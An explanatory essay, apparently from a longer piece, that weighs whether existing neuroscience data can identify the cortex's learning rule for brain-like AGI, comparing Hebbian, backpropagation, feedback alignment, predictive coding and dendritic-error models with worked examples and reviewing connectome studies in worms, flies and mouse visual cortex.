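Errors in published findings need not prevent a theorist from telling the correct theory from a guess. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 independent yes-or-no findings about the cortex, each with an 80% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so a theorist who insists on fitting every finding will almost certainly reject the correct theory. But that theory would still match 16 findings on average, while a theory whose predictions were random guesses would match 10 on average and have less than a 1% chance of matching 16 or more.

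Real theorists, however, design their theories to fit findings they already know rather than guessing, so a wrong theory can match as many findings as the correct one. George and Hawkins began with a shared theory and much the same literature, but George arrived at a layered vision system and Hawkins at thousands of voting columns. Theorists also disagree about the rule by which synapses change.

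People who know the field disagree about whether the existing data can settle such questions. One commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* had worked for a long time in a laboratory that built detailed models of the cortex. He or she thought the available data didn't constrain those models enough, partly because researchers built them by hand and could adjust them from one small test to the next. Another commenter, who had studied neuroscience for several years, told Byrnes under an earlier post that the data were very close to sufficient, and perhaps already sufficient. That commenter had stopped trying to work out the algorithm for fear of what others might do with it.

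Byrnes has the same fear. He hopes the researchers looking for the algorithm will fail, at least until somebody knows how to make the resulting AI safe. People who think the algorithm is within reach therefore have a reason not to publish it, which makes their confidence hard to check. Byrnes's work that Marblestone praised in Asterisk doesn't answer the question, because it doesn't include a worked-out learning algorithm for the cortex.

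The best reply to the problem of rival theories is that an AGI builder needs a theory to work, not just to fit the findings. If two theories fit the same papers but only one leads to a program that learns well, the builder can choose that one. If both do, the builder can use either, though neuroscientists will still want to know which one the brain uses. This reply is much less helpful early on, when every theory is incomplete and every program based on one performs badly.

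### How much experimenting would remain?

The former cortical modeller also expected that reproducing cortical learning would take a lot of experimentation and wouldn't happen all at once. Byrnes partly agreed, saying that people have been working out the algorithm for decades and still are. He claims that early versions will be unimpressive, and that by the time one can do something important that existing AI can't do better or more cheaply, the algorithm will be almost finished. From that point, he expects zero to 30 person-years of research to be enough to reach AI far beyond human ability.

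Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but taking it from there to well above human level requires little extra work. A commenter replied that chess and Go programs took many years to get through the human range. Both claims can be true, because Byrnes is talking about one successful design and the commenter about the whole field, which went through many worse designs first. A theorist with a half-correct account of the cortex would be in much the same position as the early chess programmers.

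Even so, this objection weakens Byrnes's timeline more than his view of the literature. Years of experiments on computer models would delay brain-like AGI, but researchers wouldn't have to wait for new measurements of brains unless the experiments kept failing and only a new measurement could show why.

### What would count against Byrnes

A discovery of that kind would be the clearest evidence against him. Suppose a new map or recording revealed a type of connection or signal that no earlier paper had described, and programs based on the cortex began to learn well only after engineers added it. The older papers would then have been missing something essential. A finding that merely surprised neuroscientists wouldn't be enough, since the brain contains many details that an AGI could do without.

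Continued failure would also count against Byrnes's view, but more slowly. In 2025 he guessed that the new kind of AI would probably arrive between 2030 and 2050, and said it could take longer, so failure by 2035 would be only weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence if many well-funded groups had by then tested a wide range of theories at full scale and all had got stuck on questions that the published data couldn't answer.

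## Which accounts of cortical learning are on the table, and can present data choose between them?

The most direct way to test Byrnes's claim that published papers are enough is to look at the narrow question of what rule synapses in the cortex follow when they change. Neuroscientists have studied this for about 50 years and have several mathematical candidates. Recently they have also begun to watch individual synapses and branches of neurons while an animal learns. If this evidence supported a single rule, Byrnes's position would look much stronger.

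Any such rule has to solve credit assignment, even though a synapse responds only to the chemical and electrical conditions immediately around it. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* compares synapses to ants that do their own jobs without knowing the colony's goals.

### The candidates, on one small network

The smallest network with this problem has one hidden neuron between its input and its output. The input is *x* = 1 and the first weight is *w*₁ = 0.5, so the hidden neuron's activity is *h* = *w*₁*x* = 0.5. The second weight is *w*₂ = 2, so the output is *y* = *w*₂*h* = 1. The learning rate, η, is 0.1 throughout. If the correct answer, *t*, is 0, the error, *t* − *y*, is −1, and both weights should decrease. The second weight is easy to correct because it feeds directly into the output, where the error appears. It is harder to work out how much to change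 *w*₁.

The oldest candidate is Hebbian learning, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a synapse gets stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together:

Δ*w*₁ = η *x* *h* = 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = +0.05

Pure Hebbian learning can change a connection in the wrong direction because its formula doesn't include the error. *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2020) left it out of a large comparison of learning rules because deep networks readily fail to train with it. Without something to stabilise them, strong connections tend to keep getting stronger.

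Spike-timing rules refine Hebb's idea by making the change in a synapse depend on which neuron fires first. If the input neuron fires a time *s* before the receiving neuron, the synapse strengthens by *A*e^(−*s*/τ), and if it fires afterwards, the synapse weakens by a similar formula. With τ at 20 milliseconds, a lead of 10 milliseconds produces 61% of the maximum change and a lead of 60 milliseconds only 5%. The rule strengthens inputs that might have caused the neuron to fire, but the change still doesn't depend on whether the firing had a useful result.

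Some biological learning rules don't require such close timing. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes one in the hippocampus, where a single long electrical event in a neuron's outer branches can by itself strengthen inputs active within about a second before or after it. Such an event could serve as an instruction to learn, but something would have to trigger it in the right neurons.

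Learning can take account of success and failure if the Hebbian change is multiplied by a reward signal, *R*, which chemicals such as dopamine could broadcast to many neurons at once. If *R* is −1 after a bad result, *w*₁ changes by −0.05. This is the right direction, but only because the hidden neuron pushes the output up. A second hidden neuron that pushed the output down ought to become more active, but the same broadcast would make it less active. A network can still learn this way through many rounds of trial and error. Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist at MIT, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that the method "works, but it's inefficient".

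Backpropagation avoids the problem by giving each neuron its own signal:

Δ*w*₁ = η (*t* − *y*) *w*₂ *x* = 0.1 × (−1) × 2 × 1 = −0.2

The factor *w*₂ measures how strongly the hidden neuron affects the output. If the neuron lowered the output, *w*₂ would be negative and the correction would change sign. In a deeper network, the formula includes all the weights between the neuron and the output.

That factor also makes backpropagation awkward for a brain. The change at the first synapse depends on the strength of the second, which is on a different cell, and ordinary synapses carry signals in only one direction. Separate fibres could carry the error back, but the strengths of their synapses would have to match those of the forward synapses, even as learning changed them. Theorists call this the weight transport problem. Standard backpropagation also calculates the output first and then holds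 all activity fixed while the errors travel back, and many neuroscientists find it implausible that the cortex alternates between two such phases. Errors can also be negative, which a neuron's firing rate can't represent directly.

Feedback alignment simply gives up on matching the weights. It sends the error back through a fixed random weight, *b*. If *b* is 0.3, then

Δ*w*₁ = η (*t* − *y*) *b* *x* = 0.1 × (−1) × 0.3 × 1 = −0.03

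It is surprising that this works, since *w*₁ would at first have moved the wrong way if *b* had been −0.3. But in larger networks the forward weights gradually come to roughly agree with the feedback weights, so the signals become more useful during training. A newer related method, information alignment, also trains the feedback weights, partly by Hebbian changes.

Predictive coding is the best-known of the energy-based schemes, in which neurons adjust their activity to reduce a quantity called energy. Here the energy is

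*E* = ½(*h* − *w*₁*x*)² + ½(*t* − *w*₂*h*)²

The left-hand term is the mismatch between the hidden activity and what the input predicts, and the right-hand term is the mismatch between the correct answer and what the hidden activity predicts. The network holds the input at 1 and the output at the correct answer, 0, and lets *h* move until the energy stops falling. That happens when (*h* − 0.5) + 4*h* = 0, so the hidden activity settles from 0.5 to 0.1. Only then does the weight change:

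Δ*w*₁ = η (*h* − *w*₁*x*) *x* = 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.5) × 1 = −0.04

All the quantities in this last formula are available at the synapse. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) calls this order of events "prospective configuration". The activity first moves towards what it should be after learning, and the weights then change to match. Beren Millidge, whose doubts about backpropagation in the cortex came up earlier, is a co-author.

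Dendritic-error models concern where in the cell the error signal might be. The main excitatory neurons of the cortex, called pyramidal neurons, have basal dendrites (branches near the cell body) and apical dendrites, which reach up towards the brain's surface and receive much of the feedback from other areas. In these models, inhibitory neurons send the apical dendrites a prediction of that feedback. If the prediction is right the two cancel, and whatever is left over is the error. Synapses then change by

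Δ*w* = η *r* (*u* − *û*)

where *r* is the firing rate of the input neuron, *u* is the voltage in the cell body, and *û* is what that voltage would be without the error.

Suppose the ordinary input contributes 80% of its value to the cell body, the error contributes 10%, and the rest leaks away. With an ordinary input of 0.5, *û* is 0.4. If the apical dendrite carries backpropagation's error for this neuron, −1 × 2 = −2, *u* falls to 0.2. The weight changes by 0.1 × 1 × (0.2 − 0.4) = −0.02, a tenth of the change backpropagation would make. Cells could therefore carry out something like backpropagation this way, provided that the right feedback reaches them.

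Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, propose instead that separate cells in the upper layers of the cortex carry the errors and pass them to deeper cells that represent what the animal perceives or predicts. They point out that in many cortical areas, neurons in the upper layers respond to mismatches between expected and actual events.

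### What an experimenter could look for

The second weight changes too, by η(*t* − *y*)*h* under backpropagation and feedback alignment. Predictive coding uses the same expression, but with the settled activity of 0.1 in place of *h* and the remaining error of −0.2 in place of *t* − *y*.

| Rule | Hidden activity when weights change | Δ*w*₁ | Δ*w*₂ | Δ*w*₁ ÷ Δ*w*₂ | Output next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
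| Hebbian | 0.5 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 1 | 1.13 |
| Backpropagation | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.05 | 4 | 0.59 |
| Feedback alignment | 0.5 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Predictive coding | 0.1 | −0.04 | −0.002 | 20 | 0.92 |

The size of Δ*w*₁ alone wouldn't identify the rule, because nobody knows the brain's learning rate. Predictive coding with a rate of 0.5 would also give −0.2. The ratio of the two changes doesn't depend on the learning rate if both synapses learn at the same rate.

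A better experiment would change the outgoing connection. Doubling *w*₂ to 4 and setting the correct answer to 1 keeps the error at −1. Backpropagation's change to *w*₁ then doubles to −0.4, feedback alignment's stays at −0.03, and predictive coding's shrinks to about −0.024. An experimenter could also look at timing, since only predictive coding in this example makes the hidden activity fall substantially before any weight changes.

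In an animal, this would mean measuring the strengths of a neuron's incoming and outgoing synapses, its activity, and the error while the animal learns. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) note in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?* that researchers can read every weight and every unit's activity throughout training in an artificial network, but that this is still impossible in animals.

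Predictive coding and backpropagation also overlap. If the hidden activity in the example takes only one step down the energy slope, with a step size of 1, it moves by −2 and the weight changes by −0.2, exactly as under backpropagation. Song and colleagues accept that predictive coding behaves like backpropagation when the weights change early and departs from it as the activity settles. A cortex whose synapses changed continuously might learn partly in both ways.

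### Does activity change before the synapses do?

Song and colleagues illustrate the advantage of settling first with the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Backpropagation would weaken the connections that lead from the sight of the river to the sound. Some of those connections also lead to the smell, so the bear would expect less salmon next time, even though the salmon was there. Under predictive coding, the shared neurons first settle to a lower activity. This creates an error in the predicted smell, and the network compensates by strengthening the connections from those neurons to the smell.

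They then simulated other researchers' experiments on people and animals. In one, people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course, one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later they felt the "blue" push against a red background, and this changed how they moved the next time the background was blue. A small predictive coding network did the same, because the push activated its hidden neuron for the blue context. A comparable network trained with backpropagation did not, because that neuron stayed inactive and its outgoing weights didn't change.

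In another experiment, people chose between two options, one of which was more likely to be rewarded. Brain scans suggested that after an unrewarded choice, people raised their estimate of the other option's value. Predictive coding reproduced this, but backpropagation again did not.

These results show that a very simple predictive coding network can explain some odd features of learning, but they are much weaker evidence that the cortex uses predictive coding. Song and colleagues didn't record any synapses, and other scientists had already explained the same behaviour with more abstract statistical models. The networks they trained with backpropagation also had activity fixed by the input, whereas a network with loops could revise its estimate of the background through its ordinary activity and still learn by backpropagation. Song and colleagues cite recordings in which a drop of juice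 quickly changed activity in several cortical areas, but almost any theory would predict that neurons respond to a reward.

### Two rules in one neuron

William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama at UC San Diego came closer to observing the rule itself in a 2025 study in *Science*. They trained mice for two weeks to press a lever for water when a tone sounded (Dolan, 2025, *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*). The researchers imaged pyramidal neurons in the upper layers of the motor cortex, using one fluorescent sensor for the glutamate arriving at single synapses and another for calcium in the receiving neuron. They could therefore compare a synapse's input and the receiving neuron's activity with whether the synapse later grew stronger.

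Synapses on basal dendrites tended to strengthen if they had been active when the neuron fired, as Hebb's rule predicts. Those on apical dendrites tended to strengthen if they had been active together with their neighbours. Wright and his co-workers then prevented some of the neurons from firing. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025), this reduced strengthening on the basal dendrites but did not affect it on the apical dendrites, so the difference is more than a correlation.

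In an older experiment, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer also found that the two sets of branches behave differently (*Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, 2022). After they taught mice to fear a sound, the outermost apical branches of neurons in the auditory cortex responded more strongly to it, but the basal branches did not.

Komiyama told UC San Diego that the discovery "fundamentally changes" how scientists understand the brain's solution to credit assignment. It certainly counts against any theory in which one Hebbian formula covers a whole neuron. But neither of the two rules depends on success or failure, so they don't explain how the right synapses come to be active at the right moment. An error signal could enter by making the neuron fire or by activating a group of apical synapses together. Dendritic-error models could accommodate that, and so could predictive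 coding, whose weight changes depend only on local activity. The study also covered only one type of neuron in one area of the mouse brain.

### Error signals in dendrites

A scientist looking for error signals in an ordinary task doesn't know which neurons ought to become more active. Harnett's group solved this problem by choosing those neurons themselves (Francioni, Tang et al., 2025, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*). They connected two sets of four or five neurons in a mouse's retrosplenial cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one set turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. The mouse got a reward when the pattern reached the target. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, but the figures here are from the 2025 preprint.

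Six mice learned the task. The researchers recorded each neuron near its cell body and further out on its apical dendrite, and measured whether the dendrite's signal was larger or smaller than expected from the cell body's. In all six mice, this extra signal was relatively high in the helpful neurons and relatively low in the unhelpful ones when the error was shrinking, and the pattern reversed when the error was growing.

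A single broadcast reward signal would have affected both groups in the same way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cortical neurons receive signals tailored to their own effect on the result, as backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and the dendritic-error models all require. When the researchers used light to activate inhibitory neurons that suppress the apical dendrites, the tailored signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn. This shows that activity in the dendrites matters for learning the task, but suppressing it may have disturbed more than the error signals.

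The design may also count against the simplest form of feedback alignment, which relies on forward weights gradually aligning with fixed random feedback. The experimenters had fixed each neuron's effect on the screen, so the weights at the last step couldn't align, and random feedback should have given about half the neurons a signal of the wrong sign. This is an inference from the design that Francioni and colleagues didn't test.

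The match with backpropagation isn't exact either. In standard backpropagation, the signal to each neuron depends on the size of the error, but the dendritic signals tracked whether the error was rising or falling. They were also faint. A computer program using the dendrites' extra signals could tell with 57% accuracy whether a trial would succeed, against 50% for guessing. Francioni and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether the signals change synapses or only help the animal with the task at that moment, or where in the brain they come from. Their origin matters for choosing between models, because Max and colleagues predict that separate error cells supply them, while in dendritic-error models the dendrite itself computes the error.

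Results from a different area complicate the choice between accounts. In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) trained 22 mice to lick one of two spouts depending on a sound. They then moved both spouts to the right, so that the left one got in the way of licks aimed at the right one. The median share of right-cued trials on which a mouse aimed at the right spout but hit the left one rose from 6% to 42%. The mice tried again to reach the right spout after 54% of these misses.

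Some apical dendrites responded strongly when the mouse corrected itself after a miss and hardly at all when it gave up. If they simply carried errors, they should have responded after every miss. The response peaked about 200 milliseconds after the tongue touched the second spout, too late to have caused the correction. It could be a teaching signal that arrives only when there is a better action to learn from. Scheib and colleagues didn't block the response to test this, and they leave open the possibility that it does something else.

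### Which measurements would settle it?

Nayebi and colleagues tested whether a learning rule could be identified even under ideal conditions. They trained 1,056 artificial networks, each with one of four rules: two versions of backpropagation, feedback alignment and information alignment. The networks had ten architectures and learned four tasks, three with images and one with sounds. During training the researchers logged the weights, the activity of the units, and how much each layer's output changed when its input changed. They reduced these measurements to simple statistics, such as averages and spreads, and trained another program to guess the rule from them.

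With complete and noiseless data, the program rarely made a mistake, and it did almost as well on architectures it hadn't been trained on. Most of its errors came from confusing the two versions of backpropagation. It could also distinguish backpropagation from information alignment in networks that were about equally accurate, so it wasn't relying only on differences in accuracy.

Nayebi and colleagues then made the data more like a neuroscientist's by adding noise and hiding most of the units. In this test, which compared feedback alignment with information alignment, activity was the most useful measurement. Recordings from a few hundred units, about 0.003% of the total, distinguished the rules well. Weights also worked well when measured precisely, but even a little noise could make a sample of several hundred or several thousand synapses useless. Measurements spread across all of training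 were better than the same number taken close together, and a program trained on one third of the learning period did worse on the other two thirds.

This is encouraging, since laboratories can already follow several hundred neurons for days. But Nayebi and colleagues didn't include Hebbian learning, predictive coding or dendritic-error models. They also trained their program on networks whose learning rule was known, and nobody has brains labelled that way. The program did worst when it was trained on networks doing one kind of task and tested on networks doing certain other kinds, for example when it went from networks that learned with labels to networks that learned without them. Neuroscientists don't know which kind of task the cortex is solving, so this weakness could be serious.

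Existing recordings are even less useful for telling learning rules apart. Nayebi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Daniel Kunin and others, which used average activity recorded from the visual cortex of adult monkeys as they looked at pictures. Those data couldn't separate many of the classes of rule, even with the architecture held fixed. They also cite a 2015 study that extracted a Hebbian-style rule from monkey recordings, but only after assuming that the rule was Hebbian. Recordings from animals that have already learned can help fill in the details of a theory without showing that the theory is right.

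*Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* (Daie, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) shows why it can help to stimulate neurons as well as record them. The researchers gave ten mice control of a moving spout through a single neuron in the motor cortex, and the mice improved within about 40 trials. The researchers wanted to know whether the connections inside the motor cortex had changed or only those leading into it. In their computer models, both kinds of change produced much the same activity in the controlling neuron and its neighbours, so recording alone wouldn't have answered the question. The models differed in how neurons would respond to stimulation of others nearby.

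Daie and colleagues therefore used light to stimulate groups of ten neurons after each day's session and recorded how the surrounding cells reacted. Pairs of cells whose activity became more closely linked during learning also tended to influence each other more strongly afterwards. The correlation between the two changes was only 0.06, but the researchers had about 82,000 comparisons from six mice, enough to rule out chance. So some of the learning apparently happened in the motor cortex. The experiment doesn't identify the learning rule, and the researchers trained the models that guided it with a form of backpropagation simply because it was convenient.

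### How well do the candidates learn?

An AGI builder cares more about which learning rules work than about which one the brain uses. Hebbian learning without an error signal fails in deep networks, and methods that rely on random trial and error are too slow. Plain feedback alignment can train large networks but falls well short of backpropagation on hard image tasks.

Information alignment does much better. Nayebi and colleagues found that on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, it reached accuracy similar to backpropagation's across several versions of a standard deep network. So a network doesn't need exact copies of its forward weights to learn that task about as well as it would with backpropagation.

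Predictive coding sometimes beats backpropagation, but on easier problems. Song and colleagues found that it learned faster in a 15-layer image network and did better when examples were few, when the task kept changing, and when the weights had to change after every example. That last condition puts backpropagation at a disadvantage, because it benefits from the usual engineering practice of averaging over a batch of examples before changing the weights, but the comparison is fair for an animal, which can't wait for a batch. Their largest image test was CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Predictive coding also takes a lot of computing because the network's activity has to settle, although a variant that changes the weights at every step of settling runs at a speed comparable to backpropagation's.

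The models with the most biological detail have been the hardest to scale. Max and colleagues report that models which construct errors in dendrites don't scale beyond two cortical areas. They say their own model, which has separate error cells, scales to many areas and matches ordinary artificial networks on tasks including recognising digits and balancing a pole on a cart. They have an interest in this comparison because the dendritic models compete with theirs. None of the experiments described here trained anything like a modern language model.

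### A shortage of theory or of data?

Published evidence has made it hard to defend the view that the cortex learns only by a single Hebbian rule or only from a broadcast reward. It has not ruled out backpropagation-like schemes with learned feedback, predictive coding or several dendritic models. Marblestone told Patel that it is hard to get at the truth while so many questions are mixed together, including whether learning resembles backpropagation, whether it is energy-based, and how cortical areas connect. He thinks the brain might use "crappy versions of backprop" across a few layers.

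To choose between these accounts, researchers still need to follow the same neurons throughout learning, know how each one affects the result, and preferably disturb them to see what happens. Francioni and colleagues did much of this with fewer than a dozen controlling neurons per mouse. Another thousand recordings of trained adult animals wouldn't replace this kind of data. Whether a wiring map could is a separate question.

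Even with better recordings, experimenters can't be sure what a result rules out until theorists work out which predictions come from the learning rule and which from the starting conditions. *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge* calls it an open question whether different brain-like ways of approximating backpropagation lead to different activity at all. The same rule can also produce different activity. Saxe and colleagues describe networks that learn the correct behaviour but develop quite different internal patterns depending on the size of their initial weights.

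This counts against the strong version of Byrnes's claim, that the literature already contains enough to identify how the cortex learns. It counts less against the version that matters for AGI, since information alignment and backpropagation can work about equally well. Uncertainty about the brain would matter much only if the cortex's rule learns something that backpropagation can't, or learns it from far fewer examples. Song and colleagues believe that the brain needs far fewer examples and that settling before learning is part of the reason. Their simulations support this on small tasks, but the brain's advantage could also come from its architecture or from the training signals Marblestone emphasises.

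## What could new wiring maps and recordings reveal that existing papers cannot?

Most of the learning experiments described so far covered one kind of neuron in one area of the mouse brain. Marblestone doesn't expect smart people to work out the cortex just by thinking harder about results like these. He told Patel that neuroscience needs better technology first, above all a cheap way of making connectomes.

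### How a map could narrow the candidates

A connectome could help test many of the proposed learning rules, because they need particular wiring. The model by Max and colleagues needs separate error cells, the dendritic-error models need inhibitory neurons that reach the apical dendrites, and strict backpropagation needs return paths that match the forward connections. One good map of a piece of cortex would provide evidence about all three.

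Suppose theorists have 1,000 candidate theories, and each new fact about wiring rules out half of those that remain. Ten facts would leave about one. A laboratory that established one fact every two years would need 20 years, while a wiring map might supply all ten at once. These numbers are invented, and assuming that each fact rules out half is optimistic, because some theories are vague about wiring and theorists can adjust the others to fit. The method also fails if the right theory isn't among the 1,000.

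Molecular labels would let researchers rule out more with a wiring map. Electron microscopes, the standard tool, show the outlines of cells clearly but very little of their chemistry. E11 Bio, the main brain-mapping project of Marblestone's organisation, uses light microscopes instead. Light does less damage, so researchers can wash the tissue and look at delicate molecules in it. That could show them each cell's type and which molecules are at each synapse. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains that these molecules help determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires. Labels for dopamine receptors, for example, could show which synapses a reward signal can affect. Marblestone accepts that even a labelled map wouldn't give the exact strengths of the synapses or be enough for a simulation.

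György Buzsáki, a neuroscientist who studies brain rhythms, would object to starting with a list of candidates. Marblestone summarizes Buzsáki's book *The Brain from Inside Out* as arguing that the concepts of psychology and AI are human inventions that may not match anything in the brain, so researchers should start with the brain, find out what operations it uses, and make up new words for them. Marblestone would spend part of the research budget this way, for example on simulating a worm or a tiny zebrafish in as much physical detail as possible. But he admits that a connectome doesn't reveal the learning algorithm to someone with no candidates in mind.

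He expects the borrowed concepts to do better because one of them, temporal difference learning, already seems to describe part of what dopamine does. Richard Sutton devised it as a method for teaching machines to predict rewards. Gershman's point that nobody looks at data without preconceptions also counts against Buzsáki, whose new vocabulary would have to draw on existing ideas too. Still, one success with dopamine is weak evidence that AI has the right concepts for the cortex.

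### The learned-content objection

Byrnes favours brain mapping and would swap 20 papers based on brain scans for one that traces connections. But he expects better connectomes to help only slightly with understanding the cortical learning algorithm. A map of the cortex mostly shows the equivalent of trained weights and gives only indirect information about the procedure that produced them. He thinks maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem would be far more useful.

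The two-weight network from the previous section shows what he means. Its weights start at 0.5 and 2, the correct answer is 0.5, and it is trained in small steps until the error disappears. Backpropagation ends with weights of about 0.26 and 1.95. Feedback alignment, with its fixed feedback weight of 0.3, ends at about 0.29 and 1.72. But backpropagation also ends at about 0.29 and 1.72 if the weights start at 0.5 and 1.77, so someone with a map of only those final weights couldn't tell which rule produced them without knowing the starting weights.

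The objection is weaker if the map includes the path that carries the error back. In backpropagation, that path must be as strong as the forward weight, 1.72, whereas in feedback alignment its strength is 0.3. The return path is part of how the network learns, so a map of the cortex contains some of the learning algorithm as well as what was learned. However, it is hard to know which fibres carry errors, and rules that train their feedback weights, such as information alignment, could end up looking much like backpropagation.

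Researchers could compare wiring maps to separate what the brain has learned from the algorithm it uses. The auditory and prefrontal areas have learned different things, so any detailed wiring they share is more likely to come from the algorithm or from the genome's building plan. Maps of newborn and adult animals, or of trained and untrained littermates, could show where learning alters the wiring. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, *C. elegans* worms have already been mapped at five stages of development. In mammals, though, individuals differ for many reasons besides training, so detecting a subtle effect would take many expensive maps. A more direct approach is to map tissue whose activity researchers have already recorded. These proposals are plausible, but so far researchers can test them only in small animals and small pieces of cortex.

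### Forty years with the worm's wiring

John White and his colleagues published the wiring diagram of *C. elegans* in 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, but in 2026 *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still described the exact relationship between its wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues activated neurons with light and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals didn't spread as models based on the anatomy predicted. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the difference came from chemical signals that travel outside the synapses and so don't appear in a wiring diagram. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* is a draft map of this signalling, based on which cells make each signalling molecule and which have receptors for it.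 The network is dense, and several of its hubs are neurons that researchers had hardly studied.

Models of the worm improved once researchers added other data, and some now reproduce particular behaviours in a simulated body. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) draws on activity recordings to reproduce the dynamics of a core group of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards.

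The worm is good evidence that a wiring diagram alone doesn't explain a nervous system, but it is weaker evidence about the cortex. The worm's genome has room to specify every connection separately, so each neuron can have its own job, and the worm has no circuit that repeats millions of times. Most of these researchers were also trying to predict neural activity rather than find a learning rule.

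### Running the fly's wiring as a program

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) got much further with the fruit fly. It turned a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses into a program. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, which count for more if they arrive through more synapses. The total leaks away over time, and the neuron fires if the total reaches a threshold. The model took the neurons' electrical properties from earlier work and used software predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. Its only free parameter was the effect of a single synapse.

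When they switched on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the program activated the motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths. They then activated 106 types of neuron in both the program and living flies. The program predicted that 11 of them would extend the proboscis, and 10 did. Of the other 95, four also did. The program also predicted, and experiments confirmed, that some taste neurons suppress feeding, although earlier work had linked them to an attraction to salt.

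Overall, 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. That figure is slightly inflated, because most of the 106 types have no effect on the proboscis and are easy to predict. Without those types, it is 84%.

The model's errors show what the wiring map lacks. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but it had no such effect in the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, so in a living fly it may work by stopping that neuron from inhibiting others. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there was no inhibition to stop. Another neuron, Usnea, seems to depend on signalling molecules that the model leaves out. The model also leaves out electrical junctions between cells, the shapes of neurons, and internal states such as hunger.

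More importantly for brain-like AGI, the synapses in this model never change, so it can't learn. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) adds learning, but with a hand-written rule because the map didn't contain one. Punishment activates dopamine neurons, and the dopamine changes the synapses between odour cells and output cells. The model learned to avoid whichever odour came with punishment.

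The author also tried two rules on the same wiring. With a rule that depended on timing, the model could learn, unlearn and relearn, and each round of unlearning brought it about 97% of the way back to its untrained state. With a rule that could only weaken synapses, it got less than halfway back the first time and less than a sixth of the way back later. This is roughly how Marblestone hopes to use maps. The wiring provided a realistic circuit in which to compare rules, though it didn't supply the rule itself.

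*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) found that such tests can easily mislead. A connectome doesn't record how excitable neurons are or how fast synapses change, so modellers choose these values, often by adjusting them until the real wiring works. Liu modelled the fly's odour-learning centre and compared the real output connections of the odour cells with shuffled ones. The real wiring scored 9 percentage points higher, even when Liu tuned each version separately, but 9 points lower when Liu allowed only values consistent with recordings from flies. With the mix of active cells suggested by the recordings, the model with the real wiring couldn't learn at all, and since flies do learn, the fault lies in the model.

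Flies have separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment, and Liu also found that keeping them separate improved learning under every method of comparison. This supports the data-first case because it concerns how training signals reach the learner, and the analysis depended on a wiring map.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MICrONS project has since come close. Over about a week, the researchers showed videos to one mouse and recorded some 76,000 neurons in its visual cortex. They then cut the tissue into almost 28,000 slices and spent six months photographing them with electron microscopes. Software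 traced more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses.

In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used the data to study which neurons connect. They focused on 148 neurons whose outgoing fibres people had checked by hand, and 4,811 neurons they contacted. Neurons that responded similarly to the videos were more likely to connect, both within and between layers and visual areas.

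The researchers found that connected neurons were more alike than pairs whose branches passed within 5 micrometres of each other but formed no synapse, so proximity alone does not explain why similar neurons connect. At this scale, the kind of image the two neurons responded to mattered, but whether they responded to the same part of the screen did not. The neurons contacted by a single cell also resembled one another more than the tendency of similar neurons to connect would explain.

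Earlier papers had already found, mostly in one layer of the primary visual cortex, that similar neurons tend to connect, so Byrnes could fairly say that the literature contained the basic rule. The new map extended the rule to other layers and areas, and to the feedback connections that are central to theories of credit assignment.

The pattern doesn't show which learning rule produced it. Hebb's rule would produce it, since neurons that respond alike are often active together, but so can gradient descent, the method of reducing errors that backpropagation makes possible. When Ding and colleagues used gradient descent to train an artificial network to classify images, the network developed the same patterns at about the same strength. The pattern is probably useful, because deleting connections between similar units harmed the network more than deleting equally strong connections at random.

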